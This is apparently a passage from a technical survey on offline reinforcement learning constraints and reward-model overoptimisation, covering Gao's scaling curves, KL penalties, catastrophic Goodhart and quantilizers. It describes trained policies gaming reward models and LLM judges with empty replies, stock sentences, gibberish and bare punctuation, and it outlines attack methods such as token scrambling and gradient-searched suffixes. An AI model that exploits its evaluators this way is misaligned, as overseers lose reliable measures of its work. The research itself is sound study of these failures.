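Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data. In each situation, the agent draws ten actions from this model. A second network shifts each action within a small range to raise its estimated value, and the agent takes the shifted action with the highest estimate. BCQ imitates the data if the agent draws only one action and doesn't shift it, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if the number of draws and the range of shifts are unlimited.

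BCQ matched or outperformed the data-generating policy in every task Fujimoto and colleagues tried. In one task, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, with noise added to its other actions. The researchers also varied the permitted search range while keeping the same expert dataset. As the range grew, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable. This is unusually direct evidence that the search caused the decline, because only its range changed.

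They also proved that, in a finite environment without randomness, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions does at least as well as the policy that generated the data, starting from any recorded situation. The proof does not cover neural networks.

Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ too close to imitation. Their method, BEAR, samples a few actions from the agent's policy and a few from a model of the data, and limits the statistical distance between the two sets. Four or five samples show roughly where the actions lie but not how often each occurs, so the limit acts approximately as a support constraint. On a million steps of data from half-trained policies, BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin. Later comparisons have been much less favourable to BEAR. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that it enforced only a loose constraint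 and performed poorly.

Wu and colleagues' own method, SPOT, estimates the density of the data-generating policy directly. It trains a generative model $\hat\beta$ on the data and then chooses the policy that minimises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lambda \log \hat\beta(\pi(s) \mid s)\big]$$

The first term rewards a high estimated value, and the second penalises actions to which the model assigns low probability. A larger $\lambda$ makes the constraint stricter. However, the formula controls an average over situations, while a support constraint by definition applies to each situation separately. A policy can therefore have a good average and still occasionally take a very unusual action, which hardly affects a benchmark score but could matter a great deal for a real robot.

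Even a perfectly enforced support constraint can let an agent leave the data, because the constraint applies to each action separately. If five actions each have a probability of 1% under the data-generating policy, that policy takes all five in a row only once in ten billion attempts. An agent that may take all five can therefore reach a situation that a dataset of a million steps almost certainly doesn't contain. Kumar and colleagues' theoretical guarantee weakens as the rarest situation the agent can reach becomes rarer in the data.

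A *sample constraint* allows only recorded actions in the training target. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does this by estimating the value of each situation with an asymmetric loss. At one setting, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pulls the estimate towards the value of the best recorded actions. Training never evaluates an untried action, but the agent has trouble finding anything better than what the records contain.

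Gulcehre and colleagues remove the maximum from training altogether. They estimate the value of the data-generating policy and choose the highest-scoring action only when they deploy the agent. The agent can still select an overrated action at that point, as the experiment with actions at the edge of the range shows, so they add a term to the training loss that ranks recorded actions above the alternatives, with most weight on records from successful episodes.

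A *neighbourhood constraint*, which Mao and colleagues introduced, allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. Their algorithm, adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ), sets this distance to

$$\epsilon\, e^{-\alpha A(s,a)}$$

where $A$ is the *advantage*, the value of the recorded action minus the value of the situation, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the distance depends on it. The agent searches widely around poor actions and stays close to good ones. With $\alpha = 1$, an action with an advantage of −1 has a neighbourhood 7.4 times as wide as one with an advantage of +1.

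To apply the rule, ANQ trains a network that proposes a small shift to each recorded action. The training objective rewards a higher estimated value and penalises longer shifts, with a heavier penalty around good actions. ANQ then uses the asymmetric loss from IQL to favour the best shifted actions, and trains the final policy to imitate them. ANQ does not need a model of the policy that generated the data.

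### Benchmark results

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on 15 datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping and on six AntMaze datasets. In AntMaze a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, usually by joining parts of different recorded routes. The scores are scaled so that 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Dividing the published totals by the number of datasets gives these averages:

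| Method | Constraint | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Density | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| BCQ | Support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| BEAR | Support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| SPOT | Support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| IQL | Sample | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 79.6 | 73.6 |

ANQ has the highest average in both groups, but not the highest score on every dataset. On medium-quality data from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 82.9 to SPOT's 86.4. Its advantage generally grew when Mao and colleagues mixed more random behaviour into expert data, or when they discarded more of the AntMaze records.

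The type of constraint seems to matter less than how well a method enforces it. The three methods that aim for a support constraint scored between 38.8 and 76.0 on the locomotion tasks. Data quality matters too. ANQ scored between 96 and 112 on the three expert datasets but between 11 and 31 on the three random ones.

Mao and colleagues also varied the overall size of the neighbourhoods. As these grew, the estimated values increased, while real performance improved and then declined. In some runs the estimates diverged. The pattern resembles Gao and colleagues' result with reward models.

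Someone therefore has to choose how strict the constraint should be, usually by running the trained policies, which undermines the purpose of offline training. Wu and colleagues tried fewer than ten values of $\lambda$ for SPOT and compared the resulting policies in the simulator. They acknowledge that extensive testing of this kind is impractical in real applications. A hospital, for example, could not try several treatment policies on patients to find out which constraint was tight enough.

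### What the constraint gives up

Suppose the untried action in the original example is actually worth 8, while the network still estimates its value at 10. The support constraint still excludes it, so the agent takes the familiar action, receives 5, and values the earlier situation at 4.5 instead of the correct 7.2.

The records are identical whether the untried action is worth 2 or 8, so a rule that depends only on whether an action appears in the data treats both cases the same way. Evidence about similar actions might help to separate them, but the constraint exists because the network's value estimates for untried actions are unreliable.

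Wu and colleagues show that if the constraint lowers the correct target by at most $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ at any single step, the total loss is at most $\alpha(\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, the target falls by 2.7, so the limit is 27. The real loss would come near that figure only if the constraint ruled out an equally good action at every step. Raising the threshold $\varepsilon$ excludes more of the network's errors but also more good actions, so no setting is best for every dataset.

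Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent can recover from a mistake, it should usually try the action once, because it loses 3 if the action is worth 2 but gains 3 on every later occasion if the action is worth 8. If one failure would destroy the robot or harm a patient, avoiding the action may well be right, even if it might be worth 8.

Experiments in which agents resumed acting after offline training give some evidence of how much staying near the data limits an agent. Wu and colleagues let SPOT act for a million steps in each of the six AntMaze tasks while gradually reducing $\lambda$ to a fifth of its original value. The total score rose from 367.8 to 569.0, out of a possible 600, and the score in one maze rose from 41.6 to 96.0. The agent was also collecting new data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from loosening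 the constraint. But an agent trained from scratch failed to learn these tasks, so the constrained policy was at least a useful starting point.

### How close is the likeness to image classifiers?

DDPG does resemble the panda attack in that both follow a gradient. Nearly linear behaviour also seems to send DDPG's actions to the edge of the permitted range, and Goodfellow uses the same behaviour to explain why a classifier labelled pure noise as digits.

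Many errors in action values, however, arise without the carefully coordinated change to every pixel that the panda attack depends on. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two situations, two actions (A and B) and no neural network. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking B in the first situation and nothing otherwise. The data contain only the best possible behaviour, which is to take B in the first situation and then A in the second to return to the start.

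The example uses an older method that estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar situations. The data contain only one record of each action, so the method's estimate for each action is the same in every situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates are 5.26 for B and 4.74 for A. The agent therefore takes B in the second situation too, where it earns nothing. The agent only had to compare two numbers, and it chose wrongly because the data contained no record of B in that situation.

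A coordinated change also has less advantage over a random one when there are fewer dimensions. The advantage is a factor of nearly 400 for an image the size of the panda's, but only about 2.4 for HalfCheetah's six motors. It is therefore much harder to exploit the network by slightly changing a recorded action.

ANQ provides a rough test of this. It searches for the highest value within a small distance of a real example, much as an attacker searches for a small change to a photograph. With a moderately sized neighbourhood, the search improved the agent's performance, so staying close to the data seems to offer real protection in these robot tasks. It offers little in image classification, where the altered panda is almost identical to a genuine photograph. The success of data constraints on simulated robots is therefore weak evidence that they would protect an evaluator with many more inputs.

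The classifier given pure noise is probably a better comparison than the panda, because both that classifier and a learned action value have to judge inputs unlike their training data, and both can be confidently wrong. Random data covering nearly every action solved the problem for the pendulum, but collecting such data is not feasible for images or text. A chatbot's action is an entire reply, so its evaluator may overrate replies unlike any in the data and may also be sensitive to small edits in ordinary ones. Behaviour-supported policy optimization applies the support constraint to language models, but ruling out unlikely replies does not by itself correct a reward model's mistakes about likely ones.

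## Do reward models have adversarial inputs, and does ordinary training reach them?

In the robot experiments, a simulator could measure how well an agent really did. A chatbot's replies have to be judged by people, and collecting enough judgments to find where the true reward starts to fall is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, which let them trace the reward's whole rise and fall. Later studies of reward models still refer to the curves they found.

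### How the true score rises and falls

The large model, called the gold standard, had 6 billion parameters. A smaller reward model was trained on its judgements. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters was then optimised to maximise the smaller model's score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Almost all the reinforcement learning runs had no KL divergence penalty.

The true scores followed two simple curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then

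$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The reference policy scores 0. The constant $\alpha$ controls the early gains and $\beta$ the later decline, and each curve has its own values of both. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of drafts, $n$, and equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 drafts and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula when they had results only for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula is less well supported. They settled on it after trying several, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

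Taken at face value, the formulas imply that overshooting the peak is much more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the true score peaks at 1,000 drafts, it falls to its starting level only at about 50 billion. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, and without a KL penalty that distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would therefore lose all its gains by about step 2,700.

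The $\beta$ term shrank as reward models grew, so the true score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data, but they had only weak evidence for this.

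In one of their examples, the gold-standard score fell and then recovered as the number of drafts grew, a pattern hidden by the averages. A small reward model with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten drafts, it picked "A sponge", which the gold standard scored at 0.48 and the small model at 0.23. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold standard scored at −0.34 and the small model at 0.90. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold standard scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

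Few people would agree with the gold standard about the pothole, so it evidently has errors of its own. The design can't detect these errors because it measures only how far a small reward model departs from a large one. Gao and colleagues list the gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. The two models may also share mistakes, since both are language models of the same family. If they do, the curves would understate the decline that people would notice.

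### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A tornado is a bad answer to the riddle, but it is still an answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for text that any reader would recognise as gibberish and that a leading reward model nevertheless scores above a good reply. (Their literature review states that overoptimisation gets worse as reward models and datasets grow, which reverses Gao and colleagues' result.)

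Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had come first on RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to get higher scores from it. A fixed substitution replaced the tokens (word fragments) in each reply with others before the reward model received it, so the attacking model could start by writing ordinary sentences and the reward model would still receive scrambled text. They chose the substitution at random in one version, and in the other they produced it by decoding one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary.

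They tested the result on 100 prompts, with eight texts for each, and repeated the experiment on a second reward model built on Qwen3-8B. The average scores were:

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random fragments | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised text, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimised text, random substitution | +43.78 | +14.81 |

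With the random substitution, the Llama-based model scored all 800 texts above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the standard preference formula, a 16-point gap corresponds to odds of roughly ten million to one that a judge would prefer the gibberish.

Random fragments scored far below GPT-5's answers, so these reward models don't give high scores to all nonsense. The high scores came from particular patterns that took a search to find. In the version with mismatched vocabularies, high scores on the Llama-based model depended on the full length of the text. Zhang and colleagues cut the texts short at various points, and every shortened version scored below the GPT-5 average. The last eighth of the text raised the score from about 7 to over 30.

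The result shows that such inputs exist, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary training reaches them, because the search had no penalty on KL divergence and the random substitution took it outside natural language before the first update. Text scrambled by the substitution scored −18.15 before any training, well below random fragments and very far below fluent answers. The starting point probably matters a great deal, because a chatbot in training starts from fluent answers. Its first steps towards gibberish would usually lower its score, and reinforcement learning would make those steps less likely. The attack avoided this obstacle by starting from scrambled text. Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also used reinforcement learning, kept to readable text.

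### Process reward models under increasing pressure

What training finds is easier to study in mathematics, where a final answer is right or wrong. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three *process reward models*, which score each step of a worked solution instead of only the finished reply. Two came from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find the first mistake, and its score for a solution is the lowest score of any step.

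Tiwari and colleagues first had GPT-4o edit existing solutions, without any search. Rewording, padding, trimming or reordering the text changed the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models by 0.04 or less on average. Introducing errors had less consistent effects. Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. The researchers also paired solutions with the wrong questions. They write that Skywork reliably detects the mismatch and Qwen mostly doesn't, but the averages they report show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Neither drop is large for a solution to a different problem.

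For the second test, they took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and used gradients to search for up to 100 word fragments that would raise the scores when added to the solutions. They then added the same fragments to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition.

| Process reward model | 2024 solutions, before | 2024 solutions, best result with added text | 2025 solutions, before | 2025 solutions, with the same text |
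|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.389 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model failed completely, and the text that fooled it worked on new problems. The results for the other two are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues credit the larger Skywork model's resistance to its size, but a weak search would produce the same numbers. The best single fragment the search found for this model left the score at 0.222, lower than with no added text. Each average also covers only eight solutions, and Qwen's average without added text was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other.

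For Qwen, they suggest that scoring a solution by its worst step prevents inflation, because text that raises one step's score lowers another's. The placement of the added text may be a simpler explanation. For Skywork, they added it to the end of the solution, which is where the score comes from. For Qwen, it had to come before the solution, and the original mistake still kept the minimum low. Most of Qwen's decline also had little to do with the search. A single added fragment reduced the score from 0.658 to 0.355, and the search with 100 fragments recovered part of the loss.

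### What reinforcement learning found

The third test involved no attack, only ordinary training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, using a process reward model's score as the reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary combines these two different runs when it reports scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

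The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To test how much their scores depended on wording, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't reflect better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems hardly changed.

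This seems to conflict with the first test, in which rewording made almost no difference. The first test used the larger Skywork model, which may explain part of the difference. It also reworded ordinary solutions. Nobody had chosen their wording to score well, so changing it had little effect on the score. In the second test, training had selected the policy's wording for its score, and a neutral rewrite undid some of that selection. Small random changes to the panda image were harmless for a similar reason.

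Against Qwen, the policy learned to write one stock sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This reply contains no mathematical mistakes because it contains no mathematics. Scoring by the worst step, the proposed reason for Qwen's resistance to added text, especially favors this strategy because each further step could lower the score. The deliberate attack couldn't use it because it had to keep the flawed solution.

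The problems were very hard for the small policy. An accuracy of 3% to 4% on a year's 30 AIME problems means about one solved problem. If a policy can hardly ever earn a high score with correct solutions, almost any increase in its score has to come from the evaluator's errors. A policy that could solve more of its problems might have become better at solving them before it started exploiting those errors.

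Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared summing a process reward model's scores for individual steps with taking their minimum. They trained policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 easier competition problems, with the process reward model as the only source of reward and a small penalty on KL divergence. Suppose a reply opens with three sensible planning steps that score 0.9 each and then makes a mistake that scores −0.5. The sum is 2.2, so training on it makes the opening more likely even though the solution failed, whereas training on the minimum, −0.5, makes the opening less likely.

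Training with sums collapsed at step 25, as the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training with the minimum raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on five tests from 39.5% to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when the reward came from checking final answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved from 33.5% to 40.3%. These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, but they show that a small policy does not necessarily exploit the evaluator's errors right away.

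The policy still exploited the reward model's errors eventually. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter policy, the learned score began to climb at around step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone. The policy ended up writing irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all. They attribute this to the reward model scoring each step without access to later steps, so a harmless first line gets a good score even if no solution follows. In the example above, the three planning steps alone would have a minimum of 0.9, so using the minimum delays this exploit but doesn't prevent it.

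Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3%, and training remained stable. That stability depended on the relative weights of the two rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward in a run with another policy, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and performance collapsed within five training steps.

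### Can training leave natural language?

The empty replies were easy to reach because many ordinary solutions open with a sentence that promises a solution, so the policy only has to stop writing earlier. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding the same failure by accident with a much larger evaluator. Their judge, a general language model with 72 billion parameters, received the correct answer and the policy's reply and only had to decide whether the two agreed. During an ordinary training run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped giving answers and wrote only opening phrases, which the judge kept accepting.

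Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten replies of this kind, including bare punctuation. On one set of questions covering several subjects, the judge from the training run accepted an average of 51.4% of these empty replies. GPT-4o accepted 10.4%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. They also retrained two smaller judges on 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and marked as wrong, which brought the error rate close to zero on most tests.

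The test replies were still, if only barely, things a person might type. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues report training that went beyond such replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with a two-stage checker. Fixed rules compared the policy's answer with the correct one, and a small language model, the *verifier*, rechecked answers that the rules had rejected. The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on the hardest dataset they recognised only 78% of the right ones. The policy could not exploit these errors, because a rejected right answer earns no reward.

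Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier to recognise more of the right answers. On ordinary test cases, the share of right answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 iterations of policy training, its rewards surged, while GPT-4o, serving as an independent judge, rated the policy's answers as getting worse. Most of the exploits were single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that equally accurate evaluators are equally robust, since the more accurate verifier was the one that failed.

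Ordinary training can therefore end in gibberish. When the reward is a simple yes or no, there may be no region of lower reward between fluent answers and the nonsense that gets accepted. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, a fluent wrong answer and a string of nonsense both get zero reward, so drifting towards nonsense does not lower the reward, and one lucky acceptance is enough to reinforce it. A reward model that scores replies on a continuous scale penalises the early steps of this drift, at least in the cases that Zhang and colleagues measured.

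### Does a deliberate attack predict what training will find?

Training mostly exploits errors that lie close to what the policy already writes. Gao and colleagues mention that their optimised policies in other experiments gave very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. A fluent model can gradually pick up that habit, the impressive wording that Skywork rewarded, or the empty caution that Qwen rewarded, with its score rising along the way. An attacker with gradients or a scrambled vocabulary can start from any text. But the policy can change the whole reply, while many attacks keep a wrong answer fixed and add something to it.

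Five evaluators have been through both kinds of test. For the three verifiers, the attack figures show how often Huang and colleagues got a wrong answer accepted by submitting bare symbols or gibberish:

| Evaluator | Deliberate attack | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | Succeeded (0.237 to 0.954) | Exploited |
| Qwen-7B | Failed (0.658 to 0.437) | Exploited within 100 steps |
| Fine-tuned verifier | Symbols 29.5%, gibberish 10.6% | Exploited after about 450 iterations |
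| The same verifier before fine-tuning | Symbols 23.6%, gibberish 20.8% | Not exploited |
| xVerify-3B | Symbols 0.2%, gibberish 0.0% | Not exploited |

The attacks poorly predicted which evaluators would fail in training. Qwen resisted the added text but failed faster in training than any other evaluator in the table. The original verifier accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original verifier's errors. That may be right, but the same policy did find the fine-tuned verifier's errors, so chance and the path training took probably mattered too.

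xVerify-3B passed both tests. It gives a verdict directly, whereas the other two verifiers write out their reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this kind because an attack has no written reasoning to derail. The advice may not extend far beyond checking answers. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues fooled, and the process reward model that Cheng and colleagues trained against, also produce scores without writing out any reasoning. xVerify has an easier job, since it can compare each reply with a known correct answer.

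The same evaluator can look safe in one study and fragile in another. Zhao and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter judge accepted bare punctuation 35% to 50% of the time on questions from several subjects. When Huang and colleagues tested the same model on mathematics problems, it accepted similar symbols 0.4% of the time. The two studies used different questions and different instructions to the judge, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the instructions made a judge much harder to fool. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial run of reinforcement learning before relying on a process reward model. Such a trial would have exposed Qwen's weakness within 100 steps, but it would have needed about 450 iterations to expose the fine-tuned verifier's. A stronger policy might also find errors that the trial policy missed.

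## Does keeping a language model near its starting point protect it from reward-model errors?

Engineers seldom train a chatbot on the reward model's score alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, in the hope that the reward model is fairly accurate on replies the reference policy might plausibly give. For a prompt $x$, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

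where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

### What the penalty does

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{C(x)}$$

The constant $C(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy $\pi^*$ is the best one because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \ln C(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

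Suppose that ordinary replies all score 10. One bad reply has a reference probability of one in a million, but the reward model gives it 30. The odds of the bad reply against all the ordinary ones are then $10^{-6} \times e^{20/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Odds of the bad reply | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00005 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.02 to 1 | 2.2% |
| 1.45 | about 1 to 1 | 49% |
| 1.25 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
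| 1 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% |

A policy that always gives the bad reply gains 20 points and has a KL divergence of 13.8. The penalty is 13.8 points at $\beta = 1$, which is less than the gain, but 69 points at $\beta = 5$, which outweighs it. The switch between these outcomes is abrupt, and predicting where it happens requires knowing how rare the worst overrated reply is and how much the reward model overrates it.

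A large $\beta$ weakens the effect of accurate scores as well as errors. At $\beta = 5$, a reply that deserves 12 points instead of 10 becomes only 1.5 times as likely relative to the others, compared with 7.4 times at $\beta = 1$. An excellent reply that deserved its 30 points would get the same probability as the bad reply if their reference probabilities were equal, because the formula contains only the score and the reference probability.

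The formula describes the best policy, which training may never reach because a chatbot learns only from replies it produces. Still, the formula gives a fair idea of which errors the penalty stops. Gibberish is extremely improbable under a fluent model. When Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text, they found a string whose probability under Meta's Llama 2 chat model had a natural logarithm of about −1,340. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by up to 26 points on average. If that gibberish was similarly improbable, any $\beta$ above about 0.02 would make the penalty outweigh its advantage in score.

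Fluent exploits incur a much smaller KL penalty. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of promising to solve a problem and then stopping, the penalty for a policy that always does this is only $6.9\beta$. Cheng and colleagues trained their mathematics policies with a small KL penalty, and the policies still ended up writing pleasantries or nothing at all.

### Light and heavy tails

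In the worked case no reply scores more than 30. Kwa and colleagues asked what the penalty can guarantee when errors have no such limit, and the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A quantity $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

which means that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function falls. Normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*. Power laws, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ falls like $1/x^3$ for example, are heavy-tailed.

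Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The construction makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and a new policy raises it to $10/t$:

| Replies made more common | Reference probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
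|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Score above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The average score rises by the same amount in both rows, but the divergence in the second is about 500 times smaller. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the rise as large as we like, and raising the threshold then makes the divergence small again.

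If the high scores come entirely from reward-model error, the policy's other replies are almost unchanged, so their true value has not improved. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although their result is that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does damage.

This construction fails when the tails are light. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would add about 10 points to the average but require a divergence of about 10. With a threshold of a million, both figures would rise to about 10,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed distribution, a limit on the divergence also limits the average score.

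They have a more encouraging theorem for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value has light tails too, but no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. (The formal statement omits independence, but their discussion says that the theorem requires it.) The normal case shows why. With true value $V$ and error $Z$, the factor in the solution splits into two:

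$$e^{(V+Z)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

If $V$ and $Z$ are independent with standard deviations of 1, their averages both become $1/\beta$. Weakening the penalty from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.5$ doubles both the average error and the average true value.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are normally distributed, replies with true values between −1 and 1 have noisy scores, and all other scores are exact. A score of 10 then almost always comes from a reply in that middle range with a large error. They report that the average true value of replies above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit works out to 1 instead, because replies at the top of the middle range need the smallest errors to reach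 the threshold. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops increasing the average true value.

The worked case also violates the assumption, because the large overestimate belongs to a bad reply. The scores are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, yet at $\beta = 1$ the policy still gives the bad reply nearly always. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence of this kind explains why the true score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

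#### Measurements of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2. The smaller model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for Llama 2's texts were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings included an outlier that made the result ambiguous.

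Random samples contain little information about very rare scores, so they also ran the search that found the improbable string. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but would gain only about 0.02 points. A policy with the same divergence that produced only the best one in 630,000 of its ordinary replies would gain far more.

This is decent evidence that heavy tails were not the main problem for these two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search found a string that scored only about two points above the average, while Zhang and colleagues, using a different method and newer reward models, found far larger gaps. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can have heavy tails, because it has only finitely many inputs. In practice, the construction works only if very high scores are common enough.

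Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must find the policies in their proof. With a fixed $\beta$, they think it more likely that the score and the divergence both keep growing, which may leave room for real improvement. If training instead holds the divergence at a fixed target, they think true value would likely hardly improve. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for an enormous one.

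### Quantilizers

Under a KL penalty, a large enough score can outweigh an action's rarity, however rare the action is. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that avoids this, which she called a *quantilizer* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Its designers start from a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions a person would probably take. The agent ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities.

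If $p(a)$ is the trusted probability of an action, the quantilizer's probability $\pi(a)$ is $p(a)/q$ for actions in the top fraction and zero for the rest, ignoring ties. So $\pi(a)$ never exceeds $p(a)/q$. For any measure of harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]$$

An agent that picks from the top 1% therefore causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. This limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of. In the worked example, the bad reply's probability rises from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. A score of 30 million points raises it no more than a score of 30, because the score affects only the ranking.

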